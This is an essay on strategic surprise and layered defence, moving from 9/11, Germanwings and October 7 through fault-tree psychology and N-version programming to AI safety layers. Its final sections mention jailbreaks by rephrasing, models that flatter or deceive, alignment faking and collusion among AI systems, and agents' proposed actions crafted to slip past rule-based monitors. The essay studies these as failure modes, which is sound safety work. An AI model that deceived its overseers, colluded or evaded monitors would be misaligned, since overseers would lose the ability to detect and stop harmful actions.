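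*Foresight-and Hindsight*, chapter 11 of the 9/11 Commission's 2004 report, names failures of imagination, policy, capabilities and management. The failure of imagination included not grasping the scale of the threat, as well as not thinking of the plot. Al Qaeda had killed fewer than 50 Americans before September 11, and senior officials weren't sure whether it was an especially nasty version of ordinary terrorism or something radically new. A week before the attacks, Richard Clarke, who coordinated counterterrorism at the White House, challenged the national security adviser to imagine the day after a major strike, but even he wrote of hundreds of dead Americans rather than thousands.

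### What people had already imagined

The commissioners found that the use of aircraft as weapons was "imaginable, and imagined". In 1995 a man arrested in the Philippines said that he and an accomplice had discussed flying a plane into CIA headquarters. In 1998 Clarke ran an exercise in which terrorists filled a small jet with explosives and flew it towards Washington. Pentagon officials said they could send up fighters but would need rules of engagement from the president, and had no mechanism for getting them. The exercise did not clearly resolve this problem.

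NORAD, the command that defends North American airspace, considered an exercise in which a hijacked airliner from overseas crashed into the Pentagon. The planners dropped the idea because they thought it was unrealistic and would distract from their main subject, a war in Korea. They also assumed that any such plane would come from abroad, so they would have time to identify its target and intercept it.

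In a paper from August 1999, analysts at the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American aviation, listed a suicide hijacking by al Qaeda among a few main scenarios but judged it unlikely because "it does not offer an opportunity for dialogue". They thought al Qaeda would want to trade hostages for prisoners such as Omar Abdel Rahman, a cleric in an American jail. There was some evidence for this, since an intelligence report in December 1998 had described a plan to hijack a plane to free him. But al Qaeda had also used suicide truck bombs, and the CIA wrote no analysis of how the group might use a hijacked plane.

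The FAA's analysts had imagined the attack, so a longer list of scenarios wouldn't have helped them. They discounted the attack because they assumed that hijackers want to land and negotiate, and nobody examined that assumption.

Flight crews had also learned to expect the older kind of hijacking. The passengers and crew of United Flight 93, which crashed in Pennsylvania, dropped that assumption as soon as they heard about the other crashes, and they fought the hijackers. SKMurphy's blog post *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018) points out that fighting back was the opposite of all the earlier advice on hijackings.

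### Expecting the wrong attack

The commissioners took their thinking about surprise partly from Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian who studied why Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941 surprised the United States. In the foreword to her 1962 book, much of which SKMurphy reproduces, the economist Thomas Schelling wrote that the government had been expecting a Japanese attack but "just expected wrong." He thought officials had been so busy with the obvious Japanese moves that they failed to hedge against the one Japan chose.

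Schelling thought planners tend to confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable. A possibility they haven't considered seriously looks strange, what looks strange seems improbable, and they see no need to consider improbable things seriously. He called the result "a poverty of expectations". Psychologists have found in experiments that people barely notice when a list of dangers leaves out major ones, so a planner with a short list may feel well prepared. Schelling's account fits NORAD's planners, who found the Pentagon scenario unrealistic, better than it fits the FAA's analysts, who considered the right scenario and gave a reason for rejecting it.

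Wohlstetter put more weight on noise, the irrelevant or misleading signs that surround the true ones. According to the publisher's page for her book, Stanford University Press' *Pearl Harbor*, some signals before the attack pointed to a Japanese advance southward or into Siberia. After the event, people forget the noise, and the true signals look obvious. The commissioners quoted her on this before judging anyone.

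The 9/11 commissioners found about a dozen reports, exercises and incidents that resembled the attacks in some way, but Clarke told them that the warnings about terrorism numbered at least in the tens of thousands. If 1,000 of those warnings described equally credible plots and only one plot happened, an official who dismissed them all would have been right 999 times. To judge whether officials should have taken the suicide hijacking seriously, we would need to know how many equally plausible plots were in the files, and the commissioners didn't count them.

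Wohlstetter concluded that planners have to accept uncertainty about what the enemy will do, and that their plans "must work without" certainty. This is close to deep security, because such plans don't depend on picking the right signal out of the noise.

### Making imagination routine

The commissioners thought it crucial to find a way of "routinizing, even bureaucratizing, the exercise of imagination". American intelligence had spent decades after Pearl Harbor on methods for this, and the commissioners reduced them to four steps:

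1. Think about how an enemy might launch a surprise attack.
2. Identify the signs that would give away the most dangerous possibilities.
3. Collect intelligence on those signs where feasible.
4. Adopt defences against those possibilities, or at least ones that trigger an earlier warning.

The commissioners then worked through the steps for aircraft. Analysts who looked at the problem from al Qaeda's side would soon have seen that the main difficulty was finding someone who could fly a large jet and was willing to die. One warning sign would then have been suspected terrorists taking flying lessons. In July 2001 an FBI report described possible terrorists' interest in aircraft training in Arizona, and in August the FBI arrested Zacarias Moussaoui after he behaved suspiciously at a flight school in Minnesota. Top CIA officials were briefed on the arrest under the heading "Islamic Extremist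 Learns to Fly", but this had no effect on warnings. The commissioners concluded that the old methods hadn't failed, because nobody had really tried them on al Qaeda.

This is a good version of ordinary paranoia. It doesn't require anyone to guess the date, the airline or the building, because anyone who wants to fly a large jet into something has to learn to fly one. But someone still has to identify the dangerous possibilities, and the example is easier to construct when we know which one occurred. The fourth step can provide deeper security. The commissioners listed stronger cockpit doors among the changes that a serious study of suicide hijacking could have suggested, and these would work against hijackers with any motive.

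Schneier, who wrote about the security mindset, disagreed. In a column quoted by Boing Boing (2009), he wrote, "I never thought that 9/11 was a failure of imagination." He blamed poor central coordination and poor local control within the FBI, along with some luck on the attackers' side. The commissioners' evidence partly supports him. The FBI's acting director didn't hear about Moussaoui's arrest until September 11, and the director of central intelligence learned of the case weeks before the FBI's own assistant director for counterterrorism did. But better coordination might not have been enough, because the director of central intelligence had the information and didn't see what it meant.

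### Defending against last year's plot

Schneier also worried that officials, when told to be more imaginative, picture one vivid attack, which he calls a movie plot, and spend money to prevent it. He argued in *Terrorists Don't Do Movie Plots* (2005) that this works only "if we guess right". If a government spends billions protecting its subways and terrorists bomb a bus, it has wasted the money.

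Because terrorists choose their targets, protecting one target may only lead them to attack another. Suppose a country has 20 equally attractive targets and perfectly protects one of them. Attackers who don't know which one it is will fail one time in 20, but attackers who can see the guards will choose one of the other 19 and lose nothing. Real targets aren't equally attractive, and Schneier accepts that there are reasonable arguments for protecting planes, since a small bomb can kill everyone on board.

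Officials still have a personal reason to defend particular targets. If terrorists attack a chemical plant, the public will ask why nobody did more to protect chemical plants, and won't accept "we didn't know the target." Schneier would rather spend the money on investigating terrorists, which can stop them whatever they are planning, and on emergency services, which help after any attack.

Airport screening rules have closely followed specific plots. In December 2001 Richard Reid tried to set off a bomb in his shoe on a flight from Paris to Miami, and American airports began making passengers take off their shoes. In August 2006 British police arrested a group that planned to blow up transatlantic flights with liquid explosives in drink bottles, and airports restricted liquids. In December 2009 a man on a flight to Detroit tried to set off a bomb in his underwear, which neither rule covered.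 The United States ended the shoe rule in July 2025, and officials cited better screening technology.

These rules probably did some good, because they closed off easy hiding places and a bomber with a more awkward design is more likely to fail. A bomber also gets few tries, like someone guessing passwords at a login page. But the rules about shoes and bottles are public, so a bomber can read them before choosing where to hide a bomb.

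### The locked cockpit door

Reinforced cockpit doors were also a response to a particular plot, but they protect against many others. The *Final Report* (2016) of the BEA, the French agency that investigates air accidents, describes the international standard that resulted from the 2001 attacks. Large passenger planes must have a cockpit door that pilots can lock from their seats and that can withstand small-arms fire, grenade shrapnel and forced entry.

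To take over a plane with such a door, a hijacker has to get past it, however original the plot. Nobody therefore has to predict whether the hijacker will carry a box cutter or a pistol, or will want to negotiate. The door doesn't stop a bomb in the cabin, and the pilots have to keep it shut even if a hijacker threatens the passengers.

The designers also had to consider pilots who fall ill. On the Airbus A320, a crew member who wants to enter the cockpit types a code on a keypad, which sounds a buzzer, and a pilot unlocks the door. If nobody responds, the crew member can type an emergency code. The buzzer then sounds for 15 seconds, and the door unlocks for five seconds. But a hijacker might force the emergency code out of a flight attendant, so a pilot can stop the process by moving a switch to LOCK. This disables the keypad for five minutes, and the pilot can use the switch again to keep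 it disabled.

The lock therefore lets the person in the cockpit decide who comes in. The crew can enter if that person is unconscious, but nobody can if that person refuses. This rule is right as long as the person inside is trustworthy.

### Germanwings flight 9525

On March 24, 2015, a Germanwings A320 was flying from Barcelona to Düsseldorf with 150 people on board. About half a minute after the captain left the cockpit, the co-pilot set the autopilot to descend from 38,000 feet to 100 feet. The captain could not get back in. The cockpit recorder picked up the buzzer, calls on the intercom, knocking and finally violent blows on the door. Ten minutes after the descent began, the plane hit a mountain in the French Alps, killing everyone on board. BEA, the French accident investigation agency, concluded that the co-pilot, who was suffering from a mental disorder with psychotic symptoms,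 had crashed the plane deliberately.

According to BEA, the people who wrote the rules for reinforced doors assumed that the threat came from outside the cockpit and never fully considered one from inside. There had already been an example in October 1999, when a relief co-pilot alone in the cockpit of EgyptAir Flight 990 put the plane into a dive, killing 217 people. Investigators couldn't determine why he did it. The 9/11 Commission Report mentions the crash among the events that prompted discussion of the dangers of aircraft. A closer precedent, with a locked door, came in November 2013, when a captain of the Mozambican airline LAM, alone in the cockpit, repeatedly set the autopilot to descend to the ground while someone knocked and called from outside. The crash killed 33 people.

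Passengers had always relied on their pilots, but the door removed a way of recovering when a pilot couldn't be trusted, because colleagues could no longer break in. Regaining access doesn't always help, since the EgyptAir captain got back to the controls and still couldn't save the plane. The door can also protect a plane from one of its own pilots. In 2012 a JetBlue captain became incoherent during a flight, walked out of the cockpit and tried to get back in with his code. Passengers restrained him at the first officer's request, and the first officer landed the plane with help from another pilot.

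Three days after the Germanwings crash, Europe's aviation safety agency recommended that airlines keep at least two people in the cockpit at all times. BEA thought this would make a pilot's suicide more difficult but not impossible, since pilots had deliberately crashed planes with a colleague beside them. The rule also lets an extra person into the cockpit, which the door was meant to prevent. The investigators considered fingerprint locks, keys that a departing pilot could take along, and moving the door so that the toilet was on the pilots' side. They found that each either weakened the protection against hijackers or cost more for little or no gain in security. Since they still considered hijackers the greater threat, they recommended no change to the door.

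Most of BEA's 11 recommendations instead aimed to make pilots more likely to report their own illnesses, as airlines and regulators had assumed they would. This co-pilot had strong reasons not to. He had borrowed about €41,000 for his training and had no insurance against losing future income if he became unfit to fly. A doctor had diagnosed a possible psychosis two weeks before the crash, but German law gave doctors no clear guidance on when they could break confidentiality to protect the public. BEA called for clearer rules for doctors, support from fellow pilots, and ways to reduce what a pilot loses by reporting an illness.

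### The plan for October 7

On October 7, 2023, the Palestinian group Hamas attacked southern Israel from Gaza, killed about 1,200 people and took about 250 hostages. Israel's army had had the plan for more than a year. *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024) describes a 40-page document, which the army called "Jericho Wall", that the attack followed almost exactly. Under the plan, Hamas would attack on a Jewish holiday or the Sabbath, using drones to knock out cameras and communications before fighters entered villages and military bases.

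Israel had a copy of Hamas's plan, so this was not a failure to imagine the attack. In July 2022 an intelligence officer briefed senior commanders on the plan and called such an invasion the gravest threat they faced. A year later a junior officer in signals intelligence reported that Hamas's elite units were practising the capture of Israeli villages twice a week. A lieutenant colonel responded to such warnings by saying, "It sounds imaginary to me."

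Israeli leaders believed Hamas was deterred, preferred governing Gaza to fighting, and in any case couldn't carry out a large invasion. JNS's *IDF presents internal probes of Oct 7 failures* traces the belief in deterrence to an 11-day war in May 2021, after which Israel thought Hamas had suffered heavy losses. Believing this, officers could find a harmless explanation for each new piece of evidence. They took the plan for a long-term guide to building up Hamas's forces. Hours before the attack, they learned that dozens of Hamas members had switched on Israeli SIM cards in their phones, but they decided it was probably another exercise because Hamas had done this in earlier ones.

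People can hold on to a belief despite a lot of evidence against it if they explain away each sign separately. Suppose an officer thinks there is a 1% chance that Hamas is preparing to invade, then sees a sign that is five times as likely if Hamas is preparing as if it isn't. The officer's estimate should rise to about 5%. A second independent sign of the same strength should raise it to about 20%, and a third to about 56%. An officer who dismisses each sign and goes back to 1% before considering the next will never be alarmed.

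The attack was also larger than the army's own worst case. According to Ynet's *'Jericho Wall'*, the regional command had prepared for a surprise attack by several dozen fighters at six to eight points. Management failed as well. Some senior officers who read the plan didn't know that intelligence had found an early version in 2018, and the army's chief of staff has said nobody told him about the plan until after the attack.

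The Israeli case is also a small test of the American commissioners' remedy. In the weeks before the attack, the army set up red teams, groups whose job was to challenge accepted views, and asked them to re-examine the belief that Hamas was deterred. They reported at the end of September that Hamas's leader was acting pragmatically and didn't want escalation, largely what the army already thought. People can therefore follow a procedure for questioning an assumption and still keep it, though one hurried exercise doesn't show that red teams are useless.

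Hindsight is less of an excuse here than it was in 2001, because Israel had Hamas's detailed plan and saw Hamas rehearsing it. Israel National News reported that a committee led by the retired general Sami Turgeman reviewed the army's investigations and found that the surprise did not come from a lack of intelligence. The committee listed a mistaken conception of Hamas as the first of six causes. Another retired general, Roni Numa, has been investigating how the army handled "Jericho Wall". These inquiries cover only the military. Yonatan (2026), in *Netanyahu promised answers after Oct. 7*, reported that three years after the attack Israel still had no state commission of inquiry, because politicians couldn't agree on who should appoint its members.

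The Turgeman committee recommended that the army prioritise readiness for a surprise war. If the army stations enough troops to meet whatever Hamas is able to do, it doesn't need to know what Hamas intends. Keeping that many troops in place costs more, and Israel also had to worry about Iran, Hezbollah and the West Bank. The approach also relies on estimating Hamas's abilities correctly, and Israeli leaders got those wrong too. But abilities are easier to check than intentions. In the weeks before the attack, sentries at the border watched Hamas practise on replicas of villages, observation posts and an Israeli tank, and reported that more and more people were taking part.

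## Why a list of dangers feels complete: the fault-tree experiments

Schelling blamed surprise attacks partly on a "poverty of expectations", and planners who expect too few kinds of attack usually don't know it. Psychologists have studied this problem with fault trees, diagrams that engineers use to work out how a system can fail. The failure goes at the top, and the kinds of problem that could cause it go on branches below. Engineers at Bell Labs devised the method in 1961. Safety analysts later used it to estimate the risk of nuclear accidents, which were too rare for the risk to be estimated from past cases.

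### A car that won't start

In *Fault Trees*, first published in 1978, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (2012) tested whether people notice when a fault tree leaves something out. Their tree covered the reasons a car fails to start, with six named branches and a seventh for "all other problems". Students imagined 100 trips delayed at least a minute by starting trouble and divided them among the branches. Two other groups did the same with trees that lacked three of the six named branches. The researchers told everyone in the instructions that the named categories probably didn't cover all the possibilities.

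Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, give the students' average answers, shown here as percentages:

| Cause | Full tree (93 students) | First pruned tree (29 students) | Second pruned tree (26 students) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4 | 43.2 | Removed |
| Starting system | 19.5 | Removed | 35.7 |
| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 | Removed |
| Ignition system | 14.4 | Removed | 34.3 |
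| Other engine problems | 7.6 | 11.6 | Removed |
| Mischief or vandalism | 5.1 | Removed | 7.3 |
| All other problems | 7.8 | 14.0 | 22.7 |

If the students with the first pruned tree had noticed that the starting, ignition and mischief problems were missing, they would have counted them under "other", raising its share from 7.8% to 46.8%. It rose to only 14.0%. With the second pruned tree, "other" should have been 61.1% but was 22.7%. The students gave most of the missing share to the branches they could still see.

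If the students who saw the first pruned tree could fix every problem named on it, they would think they had prevented 86% of starting failures. By the estimates of the students who saw the full tree, fixing those same problems would prevent 53%.

Professional mechanics with an average of about 15 years' experience made the same mistake. Thirteen saw the full tree and 16 saw the first pruned tree. By the first group's estimates, "other" should have risen from 6.0% to 44.1% when branches were removed, but the second group put it at 21.5%. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics "almost as insensitive" as lay people. That seems a little harsh, since the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share into "other" and the students only 16%, though the groups were small. The mechanics still failed to move more than half of the missing share.

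A second study gave the same result. People who saw a pruned tree also judged the car less likely to fail to start, from any cause, than people who saw the full tree did.

Fischhoff and colleagues also varied how the tree presented each branch. Adding detail under a branch's heading made little difference to people's estimates. But when they split one branch into two, each with its own heading, people thought the same problems caused about 30% more failures.

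### The dispute over the cause

The original explanation was availability, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Unlike "ignition system," the label "all other problems" brings almost no particular faults to mind.

Two explanations make the students look more sensible. The categories might have been ambiguous, so that a student who couldn't find a branch for a bad starter motor reasonably counted it under "battery". Or the students might have trusted whoever drew the tree to include all the important causes.

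Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested all three explanations. They watched people list causes, had them sort causes into categories, and varied how credible the story behind the tree was. Availability was a widespread problem, and ambiguity made it worse. Credibility explained none of the error, although people had clear ideas about what a credible fault tree looks like.

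The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed a more general account in *Support Theory* (1994). They argued that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so the same event can seem more or less likely depending on the description. Listing the ways it could happen makes it seem more likely, and listing the alternatives makes it seem less likely. To check whether people were just taking a hint from what the researcher chose to mention, they asked each person to take the last digit of their own phone number and estimate what percentage of couples had that many children. A random digit gives no hint, but the average estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%.

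Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, suggested that people start by giving every listed category an equal share of the probability and don't adjust far enough towards what they believe. They found this bias even in leading experts on decision analysis, though it was weaker in people who knew more about the subject. They argued that availability and ambiguity don't fully explain it.

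Equal shares can't fully explain the car experiment either. A student who gave equal shares to all seven branches of the full tree would put a total of 57% in "other" and the three branches that the pruned tree lacks. With the pruned tree's four branches, the same student would put 25% in "other", a fall of 32 points. If the student then adjusted towards an opinion that didn't depend on the tree, the fall would be smaller. The actual falls were 33 points for the first pruned tree and 38 for the second, so availability probably contributed as well.

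If Fox and Clemen are even partly right, a longer list can make people more complacent about what isn't on it. An equal share for "other" is 25% when three dangers are named, but only 5% when 19 are. That share would shrink even if every new entry were a variant of an attack already on the list. A security team that listed 19 attacks and blocked them all could feel that it had dealt with 95% of the problem, whatever the true figure was.

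### Thinking of more causes

An obvious correction is to have people think of further causes before they estimate the remainder, and this does change their answers. In one experiment, 32 men with experience of planning searches considered an invented case of a missing person. Those who first worked through five ways the person could have left the search area thought it more likely that the person was outside it. This could usefully remind a search team to look elsewhere, but because the case was invented, we can't tell whether the estimates became more accurate.

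The same exercise can also backfire. In Chezy Ofir's *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000), people asked to think of more causes gave "other" a smaller share than people asked to think of fewer. Thinking of many causes felt difficult, and they seem to have concluded that few were left. In further experiments, people who knew little about the subject relied on this feeling of difficulty, while people who knew more relied on the causes they had recalled. So the exercise should work best for experts. A less experienced team that struggles to think of a twentieth attack may conclude that none exists.

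People also omit things they already know from lists they write themselves. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, asked business students to write down everything that mattered to them when choosing a business school, then showed them a master list of 28 possible objectives. On average, the 62 students who completed the task had written down 7.4 objectives and ticked 13.6 on the master list as relevant. Of those 13.6, 7.6 matched nothing they had written. Seventy-one percent of the students had missed at least one of their own top five objectives. Students who wrote longer lists didn't miss fewer objectives.

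More time didn't solve the problem. In another study by Bond and colleagues, 28 students choosing a summer internship had a week to think about what they wanted from it, and were sent a reminder and encouraged to consult other people. They still missed 7.9 relevant objectives on average, more than the 6.8 they had thought of. They rated the missed objectives almost as important as their own, at 6.8 against 7.4 on a nine-point scale. They gave only 2.9 to a bogus objective that the researchers had slipped into the master list, which suggests they weren't just ticking things they didn't care about.

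Listing threats to a system is different from listing objectives, but both depend on what people remember. The master list helped people recall many more objectives, which is a good argument for shared catalogues of known attacks. However, several students in the first study wrote in objectives the list lacked, including the school's ranking, and the researchers added three of these to the next version. A catalogue of attacks can grow in the same way, but only after someone has thought of a new attack or suffered one.

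### Other reasons that blocking attacks feels rigorous

Acting on a danger can also make people less worried about it than they should be. The psychologist Elke Weber coined the term "single-action bias" for the tendency to take one step against a worrying risk and then stop. In research published in 1997, Weber found that farmers in the American Midwest who worried about climate change tended to change how they farmed, protect themselves financially against price changes, or support government action, but hardly ever did more than one of these, even where a combination might have been wiser. Weber's explanation is that the first step relieves the worry that would have prompted the second.

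The farmers may also have had limited money, or thought that one measure was enough. The bias doesn't fit ordinary paranoids well, because they take many steps. It applies better to a company that buys one security product and relaxes. It may also apply to each attack on a paranoid's list, if blocking the attack relieves the worry that could have led someone to ask why the attack was possible.

Partial protection can even leave people worse off. Slovic and colleagues cite research on dams and levees, which make floods rarer but encourage people to build on the land they protect. Each remaining flood then did so much more damage that the average yearly loss was higher than before the dams existed.

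A team also sees the measures it has taken, and the work that went into them, much more easily than an assumption nobody has noticed. In experiments reported by Slovic and colleagues, people said which of two causes of death was more common and gave the odds that they were right. They were right 73% of the time when they gave odds of 100 to 1, and 90% of the time when they gave odds of a million to one or more. Thirty percent of participants gave odds above 50 to 1 to the false statement that homicide is more common than suicide. The psychologists thought a key reason for this overconfidence was that people don't realise their knowledge rests on assumptions, which are often shaky. Here, people may have assumed that a cause of death which comes to mind easily must be common.

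Experts have the same trouble. Seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before the clay beneath it failed. Each also gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the true height, but none of the seven ranges contained it.

People can also count each blocked attack as a success. When Teton Dam in Idaho collapsed in 1976, a congressional committee blamed its engineers' unwarranted confidence that they had solved the many serious problems that came up during construction. The engineers could just as well have taken those problems as a sign that the site had others. A count of fixed flaws can also leave out important work. The most important Shellshock patch had no CVE number, so a count of catalogued flaws would have missed it.

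Auditors also reward measures they can count. The American retailer Target passed an audit under the payment card industry's security standard in September 2013, and within three months thieves had stolen about 40 million card numbers from the company. Companies that fail such audits may be in more danger still, so one theft doesn't show that the standard was useless. But the standard was also slow to drop bad rules. Until 2024 it required companies to make staff change their passwords every 90 days, although NIST had advised against routine changes in 2017.

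Auditors have good reasons to prefer checklists. They can check whether a firewall is switched on at any company, and two auditors will usually agree on the answer. Judging whether a whole argument for a system's safety is sound takes an expert, and experts can be wrong. In *Engineering judgement in reliability and safety and its limits*, Strigini asks how well expert engineers combine different kinds of evidence with their own experience when they assess a product. The embankment predictions suggest that a company shouldn't rely on a confident expert without some check.

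### From car trouble to attackers

The car experiments collected people's estimates, and nobody compared them with garage records. When Slovic and colleagues write that "other" should have been 46.8%, they mean it should have matched the answers of people who saw the full tree. Those people may have been wrong too. The experiments therefore show that people's answers depend on the list they see, but don't show which list gives the right answer.

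A longer list can also make people too worried. Slovic and colleagues imagine an engineer who tries to reassure an audience about burying nuclear waste by explaining how unlikely each kind of leak is. The listeners might go home thinking they hadn't realised so many things could go wrong. A security team could likewise spend too much on the attacks it has discussed most.

Causes missing from a list also matter more in security than they do for cars. By the full-tree estimates, a driver who fixed only the battery, fuel and engine problems would prevent about half of all starting failures. But an attacker who finds some routes blocked can switch to one that the list left out. The omissions matter less where attackers get only a few tries, as on a login page.

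The assumptions in a safety story are also a list, and people can miss gaps in it just as the students did. The story about 50-bit passwords, for example, left out the assumption that every guess goes through the login page. When the reasoning is written out, a missing assumption is somewhat easier for a reviewer to spot than a missing branch on a fault tree, because it leaves a step that doesn't follow from the ones before it.

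Even a careful argument may contain a mistake that nobody has found. In 1976 the physicist John Holdren made this objection to analysts' tiny accident probabilities for nuclear reactors. Suppose analysts estimate the risk of an accident at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that they have missed something serious and the risk is really one in a thousand. The overall risk is then about 11 in a million, and almost all of it comes from the chance that the analysts are wrong.

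## Layers of defense that fail together

Even a careful argument may contain a mistake, so it seems sensible to add a second defence in case the first fails. Security engineers call this defence in depth, which means using several protective layers so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. It helps less when one event can defeat several layers at once.

In Yudkowsky's essay, Coral asks Amber why she doesn't also encrypt the key to her password file, then encrypt that key, and so on, until she has seven keys in seven places. Amber feels this would be silly but can't say why. Coral explains that the keys aren't independent, because whatever let an attacker read the first would probably expose the rest. Extra keys could even make things worse, because Amber needs special code to hide each one, and a bug in that code might let an attacker read the disk.

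### The arithmetic of a shared cause

Suppose three layers each miss 10% of attacks. If they fail independently, 0.1% of attacks (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) get past all three.

Suppose that 2 of those 10 percentage points come from a cause that defeats all three layers at once, such as a way to read the whole disk. That cause lets through 2% of attacks. For the other 98%, each layer fails about 8.2% of the time, so all three fail together about 0.05% of the time. In total, about 2.05% of attacks get through, roughly twenty times as many as with independent layers.

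A fourth layer with the same weakness would lower the total only to 2.004%, and adding more such layers could never lower it below 2%. Reducing the shared cause's contribution from 2 percentage points to 1 would lower the total to about 1.1%. A designer with three layers may therefore gain more by looking for what they have in common than by building a fourth.

### Twenty-seven programs for one job

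Engineers once hoped to get very reliable software by having several teams write the same program separately, running all the versions and taking the majority answer. They called this N-version programming. It relies on different teams making different mistakes.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested this by having students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, write 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students all worked from one specification, and the researchers told them not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared the answers with those of another, heavily tested program.

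The individual versions were very good. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, when about 127 would be expected if they failed independently, according to a calculation in The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two inputs, eight versions failed together. One version from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and a version from Irvine failed on all of them. If those two had failed independently, they would probably have had no failures in common.

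About half of the faults involved two or more versions. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact mathematics but can give wrong answers with a computer's limited precision. More than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, not only when it is zero. The students worked separately, but they found the same parts of the problem hard. Even the version by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others.

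The experiment used one small program, and most of the programmers had little work experience. Knight and Leveson concluded only that voting may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it is useless. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that these critics had described it inaccurately.

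Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI in place of the students. It used five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting versions passed the first 200 tests. Two or more of these failed together on 429 of the million inputs, against about 115 expected. Many versions contained the same mistake about the smallest circle that can enclose three points. Even among the 158 pairs of faulty versions from different tools, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs.

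Voting still helped. On average, a single version failed on 387 inputs and a group of three on 131. But one very bad version accounted for more than half of the failures, and without it the average for a single version would have been about 173. Two good versions can outvote a bad one unless they share its mistake. The worst groups of three still failed on 419 inputs.

### Why AI developers rely on layers

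AI developers use defence in depth because none of their methods is reliable alone. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) list the main safeguards and their weaknesses in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review with guidance from more than 100 experts. For example, people can sometimes get harmful answers by rephrasing a request or splitting it into small steps, and too much training for human approval can make a model flatter or deceive people. They conclude that preventing some harms may take several layers, such as a safety-trained model, filters on its inputs and outputs, and a content monitor.

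Developers were already adopting defence in depth in 2025, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025). OpenAI says that after incidents with a model built for long tasks, it paused internal use of the model and rebuilt the safety system around this strategy.

Layers can also give defenders more time. An attacker who has to get past a filter, the model's training and a monitor will usually need more attempts, and each attempt gives somebody a chance to notice. If one layer has a hole, the others can limit the damage while the developers fix the hole. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) extends the idea beyond the AI system. It adds preparing society for failures and misuse to three other areas of research, which are risk assessment, safe development and control, because the growing number of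 incidents shows that prevention isn't enough.

### Do alignment methods share weaknesses?

Dung and Mai (2025) show in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* how much depends on whether the layers fail together. If ten methods each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all ten will fail together once in 10 billion times, far less often than a single method that fails 1% of the time. If the ten always fail together, they fail 10% of the time, ten times as often as the single method.

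Dung and Mai then compared seven alignment methods:

- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's judgements of its answers.
- Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses another model's judgements, based on rules that people wrote.
- Weak-to-strong generalisation uses a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model.
- Debate has two AI systems argue in front of a human judge.
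- Representation engineering finds and changes a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty.
- Scientist AI is a proposal for a system that explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals.
- Iterated amplification has a person break hard tasks into parts for weaker AI systems, then trains a stronger system on the result.

For each method, they asked whether it might fail under seven conditions:

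| Condition | RLHF | RLAIF | Weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering | Scientist AI | Iterated amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers won't accept the cost of safety | No | No | No | Unclear | No | Yes | Yes |
| AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear | No |
| Models learn early to pretend to be aligned | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
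| AI systems collude | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear | No |
| Training on a narrow bad task causes wider misbehaviour | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Checking work isn't much easier than doing it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to new situations | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

If a developer combined RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation, all three layers might fail under the same five conditions. These three are also among the cheapest to use. Debate and representation engineering make a better pair, because only the last condition is marked "yes" for both. But Dung and Mai don't know whether the two would work together in practice.

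The table records Dung and Mai's judgements, which they call exploratory. It marks iterated amplification as safe from deception and collusion, but their text says the method may be prone to both. Two methods can also have the same weakness without failing in the same cases. So the table is more useful for choosing which combinations to test than for estimating how likely they are to fail.

### Measuring layers together

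Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured this for safeguards that check the actions AI agents propose, such as deleting a database. One layer used 174 fixed rules to look for patterns in the text of the action. The others were language models acting as judges. Yang tested the layers on 560 actions that they should have blocked.

Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of these actions. If their misses had been independent, about 1.1% of the actions would have got past both, but 5.2% did. The rules missed 13.4% on their own, but only 1.3% got past both the rules and one of the same judges, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. Adding the rules, which worked differently, to that judge therefore reduced misses more than adding the second judge did, even though the rules alone missed more.

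Yang found no clear advantage in using judges from different companies. Mixing companies may help even less in the future, since *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites evidence that models' errors become more alike as they become more capable.

Yang's results also show why testing a layer alone can be misleading. A pack of extra rules for cloud computing cut the rule layer's misses by a fifth, but added nothing when combined with any group of three judges, because the judges had already caught the relevant actions. A layer can also be independent of the others and still perform poorly. The rules missed 53% of one set of actions outside the areas they usually cover. The experiment also didn't include attacks adapted to the safeguards. An attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them, so that only the judge could catch it.

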